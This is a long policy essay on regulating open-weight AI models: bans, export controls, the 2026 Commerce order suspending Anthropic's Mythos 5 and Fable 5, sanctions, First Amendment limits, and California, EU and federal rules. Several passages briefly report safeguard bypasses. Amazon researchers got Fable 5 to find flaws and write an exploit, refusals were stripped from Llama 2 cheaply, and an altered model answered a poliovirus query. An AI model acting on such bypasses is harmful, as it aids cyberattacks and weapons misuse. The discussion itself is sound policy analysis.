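A ban can also lead people to hide their use of open models. Anysphere did not tell customers that it had built its coding model on one from Moonshot, even though this use was legal. A ban on business use or on Chinese models would give such a company a much stronger reason to hide the model's origin. Inspectors would have to work out where an altered and renamed model came from, which takes skill and sometimes luck.

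A ban on hosting would send some customers abroad, to Moonshot's servers in China or to hosts in countries without a ban. The police would learn less about what those customers were doing, and the Chinese government might get more information about the ones using Moonshot's servers.

MacCarthy accepts that outlawing dangerous models would "drive them underground", but he considers that an advantage because ordinary companies and users would then avoid them as they avoid stolen credit cards. His argument is quite persuasive for the models he has in mind, which have failed a safety assessment. It is much less persuasive for Qwen or Kimi K3 in everyday office work, where a company might well decide that the savings justify breaking the law.

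### Download sites, servers and gun laws

MacCarthy's main reply to Peng is that people need somewhere to get the weights and somewhere to run them. Most would use a site such as Hugging Face and a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which are subject to American law. These are chokepoints, places in the supply chain where a government can enforce a rule on a few companies instead of millions of users. Khawam also thinks controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

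Download sites are easier to control than direct file sharing. Hugging Face could take down a model's official page in minutes, but would have a harder time removing altered copies posted under other names. People can also share files with each other, as they have done with films for decades, so a takedown would stop casual users more reliably than people determined to get the model.

The servers are a more serious obstacle, because few people own the chips that a model like Kimi K3 needs. A government could tell cloud companies to stop offering the model as a ready-made service. But a customer can also rent an empty server and install the model there, and the cloud company would see the account and the bill but not the file. To enforce a ban fully, the company would have to look inside the servers its customers rent, and hospitals and banks rent servers on the understanding that nobody does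 that.

Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some open-weight models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device, without a server. The largest open-weight models take two to four months to catch up with the frontier, and small models take up to a year. Control over servers can therefore restrict a given ability for perhaps eight to ten months after the largest open-weight models gain it, until people can run a small model with that ability at home.

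MacCarthy also compares AI with guns. He thinks gun bans in many countries have made the public much safer, although opponents of gun control say that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have them. He adds that governments outlaw copyright infringement and child sexual abuse images even though criminals ignore those laws.

Copyright law is a closer comparison than gun control, because films, like models, cost almost nothing to copy. It has never stopped piracy, but it has made piracy inconvenient enough that most people pay for a legal service. A similar law could keep dangerous models away from most people who have only a passing interest in misusing them.

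How much harm a ban on open models would prevent depends on whom it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people would misuse a model and ten of them have the skill to do great damage. If a ban stops 900 of the 1,000 but only two of the ten, because skilled people know how to get round it, petty misuse falls by about 90% and serious misuse by 20%. An imperfect ban therefore works better against common crimes, such as making fake nude images, than against the catastrophes that concern Lessig. A 20% reduction in the chance of a catastrophe would still be worth a lot.

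### What six more months would buy

A ban that only delays the spread of a dangerous ability can still prevent harm. UK AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, when defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar abilities without the safeguards. In *The Once And Future Fable #5*, the blogger thezvi argues that defenders need a better model first, because attackers who start at the same time can do a lot of damage before anyone finishes patching.

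This example uses invented numbers to estimate the effect of a ban that lengthened the gap between closed and open-weight models from 6 months to 12. In January, a closed model gains the ability to break into a common type of network, and 1,000 networks are exposed. Every six months, defenders fix half of the networks still exposed, which leaves 500 in July, 250 the next January, and so on. Criminals cannot attack these networks until an open-weight model has the same ability. From then on, the number of successful attacks in each six-month period equals 10% of the number of networks exposed at its start.

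With a 6-month gap, there are 50 attacks in the first six months after the release, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, for a total approaching 100. With a 12-month gap, the series starts at 25 and the total approaches 50. The ban prevents the 50 attacks that would have happened during the extra six months.

| Change to the example | Attacks without the ban | Attacks with the ban | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
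| None | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Defenders fix only a tenth of the exposed networks each half-year | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| Criminals do a fifth as well with closed models before the release | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| A foreign developer publishes after 7 months anyway | 100 | 92 | 8 |
| The ban slows repairs from 50% to 40% each half-year | 100 | 90 | 10 |

When defenders are slow, the ban prevents more attacks in total, but only 10% of them instead of half. Most of the networks are still exposed when the open-weight model arrives. A government that wanted to make good use of the delay would also have to pay for repairs.

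In this example, misuse of closed models takes away only a fifth of the benefit, while a foreign release after seven months takes away more than four-fifths. At least with these numbers, the argument about foreign developers is much stronger than the one about closed models.

A lasting ban might slow repairs, because some defenders depend on open-weight models and would be left with models six months older than they would otherwise have. If the rate of repair fell to 35%, there would be about 121 attacks with the ban, more than without it. A government could reduce this risk by making sure these defenders get access to closed models before the ban takes effect.

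The example also leaves out what honest users would lose. Unless the ban covered only models with dangerous abilities, hospitals, start-ups and researchers would wait an extra six months for every new open-weight model.

A 12-month gap between closed and open-weight models would be longer than any UK AISI has measured for hacking, and the gap has been shrinking. UK AISI also warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April. Extra time would help defenders most just after such a jump, when they have the most to fix.

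### Which bans the arguments defeat

A ban on business use would not stop crime, because the people who have to obey it are not the ones committing the crimes, and it would not delay criminals' access to a capable model. A ban on Chinese models would fail for the same reasons, and also because a hacker could use an American model instead. Either ban might still reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers, but that is a different aim and needs its own defence.

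A ban on hosting would work better. It would make casual misuse less convenient and keep the largest models away from people who cannot set up their own server. But some customers would move to foreign hosts, and the ban would become much less effective once smaller models caught up.

Whether a ban on publishing open models would prevent harm depends on which countries take part. An American ban alone would have left the best open-weight model of 2026 available to everyone. A ban that also covered Chinese developers could lengthen the gap, though misuse of closed models would reduce the benefit. None of the five objections shows that this broader ban would fail, so the case against it has to rest on what honest users would lose, the power it would give a few companies, and the difficulty of getting Beijing to agree. Those are good reasons to limit the ban to models shown to have a dangerous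 ability, which is roughly what Lessig and MacCarthy want.

Other rules might work where some bans fail, because each objection depends on a particular feature of the ban it defeats. A ban on business use fails because it applies to the wrong people, but a limit on chip sales applies to the companies that make and sell chips. A recall fails because it comes too late, a problem that testing before release avoids. Amodei thinks a blanket ban is the wrong remedy but supports three other measures.

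Some measures to lengthen the gap do not need a law. Zhou reports that Anthropic added defences against distillation in October. One stops customers from editing the history of a conversation, which people had done to extract the model's reasoning. If it works, rivals will have to do more of their own training, which takes time and chips.

A more serious objection to tests is that they are pointless for open-weight models, because people can remove the safeguards afterwards. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked an altered Chinese model how to make poliovirus in order to start a pandemic, and it answered. MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, which is true but does not make testing an open one more useful. A better reply is that developers can test the model without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss before deciding whether to publish it.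 The result shows what the model could do for a criminal, and a regulator can act on it while the developer still holds the only copy.

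## How export controls, sanctions and free-speech law apply to weights

Congress has not passed a law to let the government act while a developer still holds the only copy of a model, so American officials have turned to export controls, which Congress designed mainly for goods and technical documents. These controls fit model weights awkwardly and hardly apply once a developer has published the weights.

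### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports of "dual-use" goods, software and technology, which have both civilian and military uses. A company that shows controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States has also exported it, which lawyers call a deemed export.

The sender must get a licence if the export requires one, which depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. Most exports need none. BIS can also privately notify a single company by letter that certain exports now require a licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department has used these "is informed" letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers.

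An American company that copies unpublished weights to a server in Singapore has sent a file abroad, whereas a customer there who uses the model through an API receives only its output. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), companies relied widely on those opinions, and Congress has been considering a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that the law does not already cover it.

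Export rules generally exclude anything that is already public. Except for some encryption software, BIS no longer treats software as subject to the rules once a company posts it on a website where anyone can get it. This exemption makes sense for a physics article, because a licence cannot keep a foreign army from reading what is in the library. The result is odd for weights, because a company might need a licence to send a model to one laboratory in China but not to post the file online, where every laboratory in China could download it.

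### The January 2025 rule

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a rule that put model weights on the export control list for the first time. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox* objects that the rule excluded published weights and so left most open-source AI development outside the controls.

Because of the exclusion, a company could in theory avoid the licence by publishing its model, but few companies would give away their most valuable product just to avoid a licence application. The larger gap was that a foreign government could wait for an open-weight model to match the ones that needed a licence.

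In May 2025, days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, which it said "would have stifled American innovation". In June 2026, the law firm Mayer Brown still described this as a policy of non-enforcement. Either way, no published rule required a licence for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 when they came out that month.

### The order to Anthropic

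Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of vetted security partners. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone, as its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) explained that day.

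*U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026) reports that in the letter, which Reuters obtained, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia would exploit the models. The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

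The department relied on two provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the other allows BIS to require a licence for an item that might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Mayer Brown found some factual basis for the concern about military intelligence users, given the models' hacking abilities, but said it was unprecedented to require a licence worldwide for every foreign person. The department had also treated the use of a hosted model as an export, contrary to its own advisory opinions. A customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing among other things that the government had exceeded its powers.

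On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic promised government testers earlier access to future models and their safeguards.

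The evidence for the order looks thin. In tests Anthropic reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which the order did not cover. Every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit. If that is right, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic ran these tests itself and badly wanted its models back, but the government has published no contrary evidence.

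The episode shows that a government can stop a closed model much more easily than an open-weight one. Had Anthropic published the weights on 9 June, people would have had three days to copy them, and the letter would have achieved almost nothing. If the bypass had exposed a serious new ability, the power to turn the model off within hours could have prevented a lot of harm.

But the same power let one official cut off users around the world with a private letter. A hospital in Toronto that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access that evening, even if its work was harmless. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

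A government could try to require developers to get a licence before publishing open weights. Just Security argues that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access.

### What the Entity List would do

The Entity List names companies that others may not supply with certain American items without a licence. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2025) explains that the scope varies by company and that many listings cover everything subject to American export rules. Another official BIS answer confirms that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the company, although buyers should take extra care with American items that may have reached it illegally.

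American companies such as Airbnb could keep running Kimi K3 if Commerce listed Moonshot, and the listing alone would not stop them from downloading the next version. Moonshot would find it harder to get Nvidia chips and unpublished American software, so its future models might be worse or arrive later. Some American companies would probably drop Kimi anyway, because their lawyers or customers would be nervous about a blacklisted supplier.

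Commerce has already listed one major open-weight developer, Zhipu, now called Z.ai. It did so in January 2025 on the ground that the company had helped modernise China's military. Z.ai continued to publish models, including GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A month later, the American company Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models. It had tried closed models first, but their safeguards blocked the analysis because it involved real attack commands. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The listing may still have slowed Z.ai down, but nobody can know what model it would have trained if it had been free to buy American chips.

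Uren wrote in July that the administration seemed certain to add more Chinese technology companies to protect investment in American models. Zhou found in mid-October that it had not listed any over distillation. In November Commerce listed a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, along with Megaspeed and related companies, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). But its stated reason was the risk that these companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorized users. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the department did not say any diversion had occurred. The listing does not cover Alibaba's Qwen models.

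A listing might also do little about distillation. If BIS stood by its June position that access to a hosted model is an export, an American developer would need a licence to serve a listed company. However, the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling models covertly, and a developer would not know to apply for a licence if the customer hid its identity.

### Sanctions over stolen secrets

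Financial sanctions can go further than the Entity List because they can bar Americans from all business with a company. On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese companies connected to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted by a jury of stealing AI trade secrets. One was Ding's start-up, and another was an incubator that had given it seed money in exchange for shares (AP, in ChinaTechNews, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026)). The department accused the start-up of knowingly taking part in, or benefiting from, significant theft of American trade secrets.

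The government could try to use the same power against a company that distils American models, but that would be a harder case. The distiller collects answers that the developer sells to customers, rather than taking confidential files as Ding did. This may break the developer's terms of service without being theft of a secret.

If the government forbade Americans to deal with Moonshot, the main effect on Kimi K3 might come through its licence, which requires large hosts to have a separate agreement with Moonshot. American hosts could no longer sign one or pay under it, so they would probably have to withdraw the model. A company that runs the weights for its own staff needs no such agreement, so the ban would be harder to apply to it.

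### Whether weights are speech

Any American law against publishing weights would also have to comply with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which requires people to get official permission before they publish.

In the 1990s, the US government treated strong encryption software as a weapon for export purposes. Officials let an engineer, Philip Karn, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a disk containing the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued over the requirement to get a licence before publishing an encryption program, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. The majority held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other. It found the licensing system unlawful because officials had almost unlimited discretion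 and faced no firm deadline or proper court review. In 2000 another appeals court agreed, in *Junger v. Daley*, that the First Amendment protects source code.

Defenders of open weights sometimes draw on these cases, but they are weaker precedents than they seem. The first court withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. The judges had also stressed that they were not treating all software as expression.

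Weights are further from ordinary expression than source code is. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that people use source code to explain ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. This seems right for most releases. People don't read Kimi K3's weights to learn Moonshot's views, for example. A researcher who publishes a small model to demonstrate a flaw has a stronger claim to First Amendment protection, because the weights are part of a scientific argument.

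Others start from what a model produces. One Lawfare article argues that language models are "pure speech" because they are models of expressive activity, though it accepts the point is contestable. Courts would then apply their strictest test, which requires the government to show a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. In *AI + 1A*, Barthold (2026) similarly argues for protecting outputs, because people have a right to receive ideas from any source and developers make protected editorial choices when they select training data and shape a model's guardrails.

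Those arguments are stronger against censorship of a model's answers than against limits on releasing weights, because people can still read the answers if the developer may offer the model on its own servers. The editorial argument also fits open weights somewhat less well, since anyone who downloads the file can remove the guardrails the developer chose. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* doubts that a chatbot's answers are communications from one human to another, but accepts that some laws on weights or outputs could be unconstitutional. A ban on models that criticise the president would be a clear example.

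Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 a federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly speech, but found that the order concerned the program's function and not the ideas in it. A court could likewise uphold a limit on weights that help people make biological weapons. The government would find it harder to defend a limit on every large model, because most of what such a model does is harmless.

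A ban on downloading Chinese models could violate Americans' right to receive foreign ideas, even though Moonshot probably has no First Amendment rights in China. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. Whether the right to receive foreign ideas covers model weights depends on the same unsettled question.

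### Safeguards for a licensing scheme

Mark and Scher think weights themselves are probably unprotected, but they still classify limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme. That is sensible, because courts could strike down a scheme without them years after companies and regulators had come to depend on it.

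The Supreme Court set out the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Within a short, fixed time, the censor had to either approve a film or go to court and prove its case there, and the court had to decide quickly. The Bernstein ruling also requires clear standards, so that an official cannot refuse a licence out of dislike for the applicant.

A law on weights might list the dangerous abilities that justify a delay and give government testers 30 days to look for them. The government would then have to let the developer publish or persuade a judge to block the release. Speed matters more than it did for films because open-weight models stay competitive for only a few months. A year's review would ruin most releases even if the developer won. But the government could not correct a mistaken approval afterwards, which is a good reason to continue the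 delay until the judge rules.

Some of the evidence, such as a model's instructions for altering a virus, would be too dangerous to make public. A judge could examine it in private, but the developer would need to see it too. The June order fell well short of this. Anthropic says the letter gave no details and that it received only verbal evidence of the bypass. The company mentioned no end date for the order. The order concerned access to a hosted service, so it did not test whether the government may stop a developer from publishing weights.

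### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list, 23 of them in AI. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since that day, although the additions are still in draft, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

A large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model was trained with at least 10^26 operations, had at least 2 trillion parameters, or ranked among the ten most capable models in the world. The abandoned American rule used the same compute threshold. Separate entries would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws.

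The draft exempts technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, applies this exemption to well-known models. Kimi K3 is over the parameter limit but exempt because its weights are public. DeepSeek V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and would be covered because of its ranking, but its weights are also public, so it is exempt too. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is over the limit and closed, so the controls would apply to it.

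Chinese companies could still serve foreign customers through apps and APIs, the kind of access Washington restricted in June. The draft targets deeper transfers, such as selling the technology, licensing it to a foreign company or installing an unpublished model on servers abroad. 荣 connects this to Manus, an AI agent company that moved from China to Singapore and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Beijing blocked the sale in April 2026.

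The exemption clearly protects files that are already public. It is less clear whether it covers a model that a developer has finished but not yet published. If publication alone puts a model in the public domain, a developer could escape the controls by posting the weights, as under the American rule. If publication counts as an export, Beijing could stop it. AsiaOne reported in October 2026 that open-source exports would get simplified licensing, which suggests the second reading, because simplified licensing would be unnecessary if open releases needed no licence. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro less than three weeks after the draft came out, so the interim rules did not stop all major releases.

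### Which chokepoint each government reaches

This autumn, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI from Chinese companies, and China's commerce ministry objected, according to Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The US Commerce Department also issued a rule this autumn to limit China's remote access to advanced computing power (discussed in Kurland, 2026, *New Export Controls on Remote Access*). Without the rule, a Chinese developer that cannot buy Nvidia chips may be able to rent them in another country.

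| Power | Chokepoint | Effect on copies already downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| US order like that of June 2026 | The servers of an American closed developer | None |
| US Entity List | Companies that supply a listed developer with chips or software | None |
| US financial sanctions | Payments to a developer and contracts with it | Large American hosts might have to withdraw the model |
| US purchasing rules | Federal agencies | Agencies stop using them |
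| US rule on remote computing | Companies that rent out advanced chips | None |
| China's draft controls | Chinese developers, before release | None |

The US government can have an American closed model shut off within hours, but it can only slow a Chinese developer by making chips harder to buy or rent. Those restrictions take years to work, and a developer that already has enough chips can still publish its next model. The Chinese government can order the developer not to publish. Since most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, Chinese law governs the decision that matters to Lessig, whether to release the weights at all.

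## Rules that tighten as capability rises

A government can regulate open models without banning them by giving developers duties that grow with what their models can do. Such a scheme needs a trigger that determines which models it covers, a duty, someone to check that developers perform it, and a consequence if they don't. Lawmakers have used training cost, training compute, the developer's revenue and the number of users as triggers, because these are easier to establish than whether a model is dangerous.

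Open weights make most of these rules harder to apply. A developer cannot count the users of a file that people copy freely, and officials gain little by ordering the developer to shut down a model that thousands of other people are running.

### California's first attempt

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, is the scheme Lessig has defended in most detail. He described it in simplified form, as covering models that cost $100 million to train or $10 million to fine-tune. The final text also required a minimum of 10^26 computing operations for training, or 3 × 10^25 for fine-tuning.

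The bill aimed to prevent what it called critical harm. Lessig lists mass casualties from the creation or use of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, more than $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and harm on a similar scale from a model acting with little human oversight. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, which is a simple test of marginal risk.

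The bill required developers of covered models to take reasonable care to prevent unreasonable risks of critical harm, to write and follow a safety protocol, and to be able to shut their models down. Each company decided what its protocol contained, but had to consider industry practice and official guidance. Outside auditors would eventually check compliance, and employees who reported violations would have legal protection. If a violation caused injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. For a first violation, the maximum was 10% of the cost of the training compute, or $10 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million.

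Lessig argued that the companies already claimed to have such protocols, so the bill only held them to their word. Whistleblowers had revealed that some companies did not follow their own protocols.

The final text of the bill barred developers from making a covered model publicly available if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, so Lessig's claim that the bill would not restrict access to models is true in general but not for every covered model. This clause mattered most to companies that wanted to publish weights, because they could have been forbidden to do so at about the point where Lessig thinks weights should not be freely available.

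### Whether an open developer could comply

Members of Congress objected that SB 1047 would make developers liable when others misused their models. They also thought nobody would build a product on an open model that its developer could turn off at any time.

Lessig replied that a developer would be liable for misuse only if it had failed to take reasonable care, a duty that tort law (the law of civil wrongs) already imposes on other industries. He accepted that the liability disclaimers usual in open-source licences may make sense for ordinary economic losses, but not for mass casualties.

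Lessig pointed out that the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. He compared it to a rule that electrical grids must have circuit breakers. A company that builds on a dangerous model could be sued for the harm its product does, so it should welcome a way to stop the model.

This answers the legal objection to the shutdown duty, but it also means the duty would have done very little about open weights. A developer could have complied by turning off its own servers while every downloaded copy kept running. The circuit-breaker comparison works only if someone can build a breaker that users cannot remove, and Lessig told Transformer in the same year that no such breaker existed.

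Lessig's answer on liability is stronger, but it leaves developers of open-weight models with a difficult problem. Under the bill, someone who fine-tuned a covered model for less than $10 million did not become its developer, so the original company still had to take reasonable care about what the altered version might do. Any company that published weights would have had to expect its safeguards to be removed, because researchers had already removed the refusals from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. To comply, the company would probably have had to show that its model was acceptably safe without them.

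OpenAI's later tests on gpt-oss suggest that a company can make that case for a model of moderate ability. For a model that could give real help with a biological attack, a company might have been able to comply only by keeping the weights private. The members of Congress were therefore partly right that SB 1047 would limit open release, though mainly for models whose release would be hard to defend. But no court had decided what reasonable care means for published weights, so a cautious company might have held back much safer models too.

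The dispute was about future models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took more compute to train than any earlier open-weight model, but less than half of the bill's minimum.

### The veto and the law that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he criticised the bill's trigger, arguing that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

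A lower threshold would have covered universities and start-ups that can least afford lawyers and auditors, though Newsom was right that a cheap model can be dangerous. His point about settings is also hard to apply to open weights, because a developer that publishes a model does not know where people will use it.

State lawmakers then shifted their attention from liability to transparency. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed this shift in bills in California, New York and Michigan, which all required large developers to publish protocols explaining how they assess risks, reduce them and keep their models secure. Newsom signed the Californian bill, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

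California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have extra duties, mainly to publish a safety framework and follow it. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state's emergency office about serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

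The law mainly addresses events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require this harm to come from a single incident. Harm from a freely available model could easily be spread across many incidents. If a hundred gangs used the same open-weight model to do $20 million of damage each, the total would be $2 billion, but probably no single incident would meet the threshold.

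Under SB 53, a developer can publish the weights of any model as long as it produces the required documents and follows its own framework. The state cannot block the release or order a shutdown. Outsiders learn more about how the developer assessed the risk, possibly including whether it tested a version without safeguards.

The revenue test also favours developers that give their models away. Open models earn about 4% of global AI revenue, so a company could publish a very capable one and still earn too little to face the extra duties. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an early federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, so a company earning less would have had no frontier-developer duties at all, however powerful its model.

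### How the European tiers treat openness

The European Union's AI Act has two tiers for general-purpose models. Every provider must document its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a "systemic risk", and the provider of such a model must also test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

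A developer may argue that its model does not belong in the upper tier. The European Commission can also move a model into that tier despite its low compute, on grounds such as its test scores or its reach. The Act presumes a wide reach if a model has at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. Registered users are easy to count for a hosted model, but nobody has to register to run downloaded weights, so a widely used open-weight model could fall below the threshold.

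Open-source developers do not have to write the technical documentation or the guidance for other companies if their models are in the lower tier. This exemption does not apply in the upper tier, which covers the most powerful models. This law is the closest existing one to Lessig's view, although it sets no level above which a developer must keep the weights private.

The exemption also depends on the licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 deny it to models whose licences restrict large users or require separate commercial terms for some uses. Meta's 700-million-user clause and Moonshot's conditions for large hosts would probably both disqualify a model.

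The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, covers open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers who publish their weights to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to companies that build on the model, because developers can hardly monitor weights after publishing them. This is sensible, since a developer can do most of its useful safety work only before others have copies of the model.

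The Commission gained the power to fine these developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a company to withdraw or recall a model, which would remove the official download but not the copies people already have. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, reported growing questions in October about whether regulators had the resources to enforce the Act. The EU had also withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability, leaving gaps in the rules on who pays when a model causes harm.

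### What compute thresholds measure

Anyone can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion, or about 3 × 10^24 operations.

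| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | EU threshold of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026), if trained on as much text as K2 | 104 billion | 15.5 trillion (assumed) | 9.7 × 10^24 | Just below |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 36 trillion tokens | 104 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10^25 | Above |

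Kimi K2 came out a year after Llama 3.1 and did better on most tests, but it took about a thirteenth of the compute to train because it uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token, while Llama uses all of them. The European compute threshold therefore puts the weaker model under the stricter rules.

Kimi K3 would cross the European threshold if it was trained on about 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion in 2025, so Kimi K3 is probably in the upper tier. But to reach SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, Moonshot would have had to use about 160 trillion tokens or do a great deal of further training. California's law may therefore not cover Kimi K3, even though the model can sometimes take over a simulated company network by itself.

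The formula covers only the main stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and developers now use much more compute for this than they did in 2024. Even if that stage had doubled Kimi K3's total, the second estimate in the table would still be less than half the Californian threshold. The formula also leaves out the compute that went into a teacher model, a stronger model whose answers are used as training data. A developer that trains on another company's model this way gets some of the benefit of that compute without adding it to its own total.

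A fixed compute threshold, like a cost limit, misses later, cheaper models that have the same abilities as the models it covers. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, an ability that first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations will need only 10^25 about 27 months later.

The trigger in China's draft export rules partly avoids this problem. It covers the world's ten most capable models, so it keeps up with the technology automatically, but it depends on a model's rank rather than its danger. If twenty models could help someone make a biological weapon, the trigger would miss at least ten of them.

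Compute still has one great advantage over a test of ability: a developer can calculate it before training starts. A low compute threshold works reasonably well for deciding which models must be tested. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold then pays for a test, and the result determines whether anything more should happen. But compute is a poor measure of which models are too dangerous to publish.

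### The bills before Congress

Several federal proposals use tests in this way. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a Department of Energy evaluation programme that would be compulsory for developers above a compute threshold (outlined in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* defines deployment to include "releasing an open-source advanced artificial intelligence system", so a developer could not avoid the programme by publishing its model.

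The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill proposed in July 2026, would have set developers' duties according to their size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports among these duties. The bill would also have let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or deployment. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, noted that it would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators in September wanted a general duty of care and a power to block unsafe models, and that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

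Congress had passed none of the three main proposals by 4 December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What the developer would face |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the company | Federal safety standards, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties |
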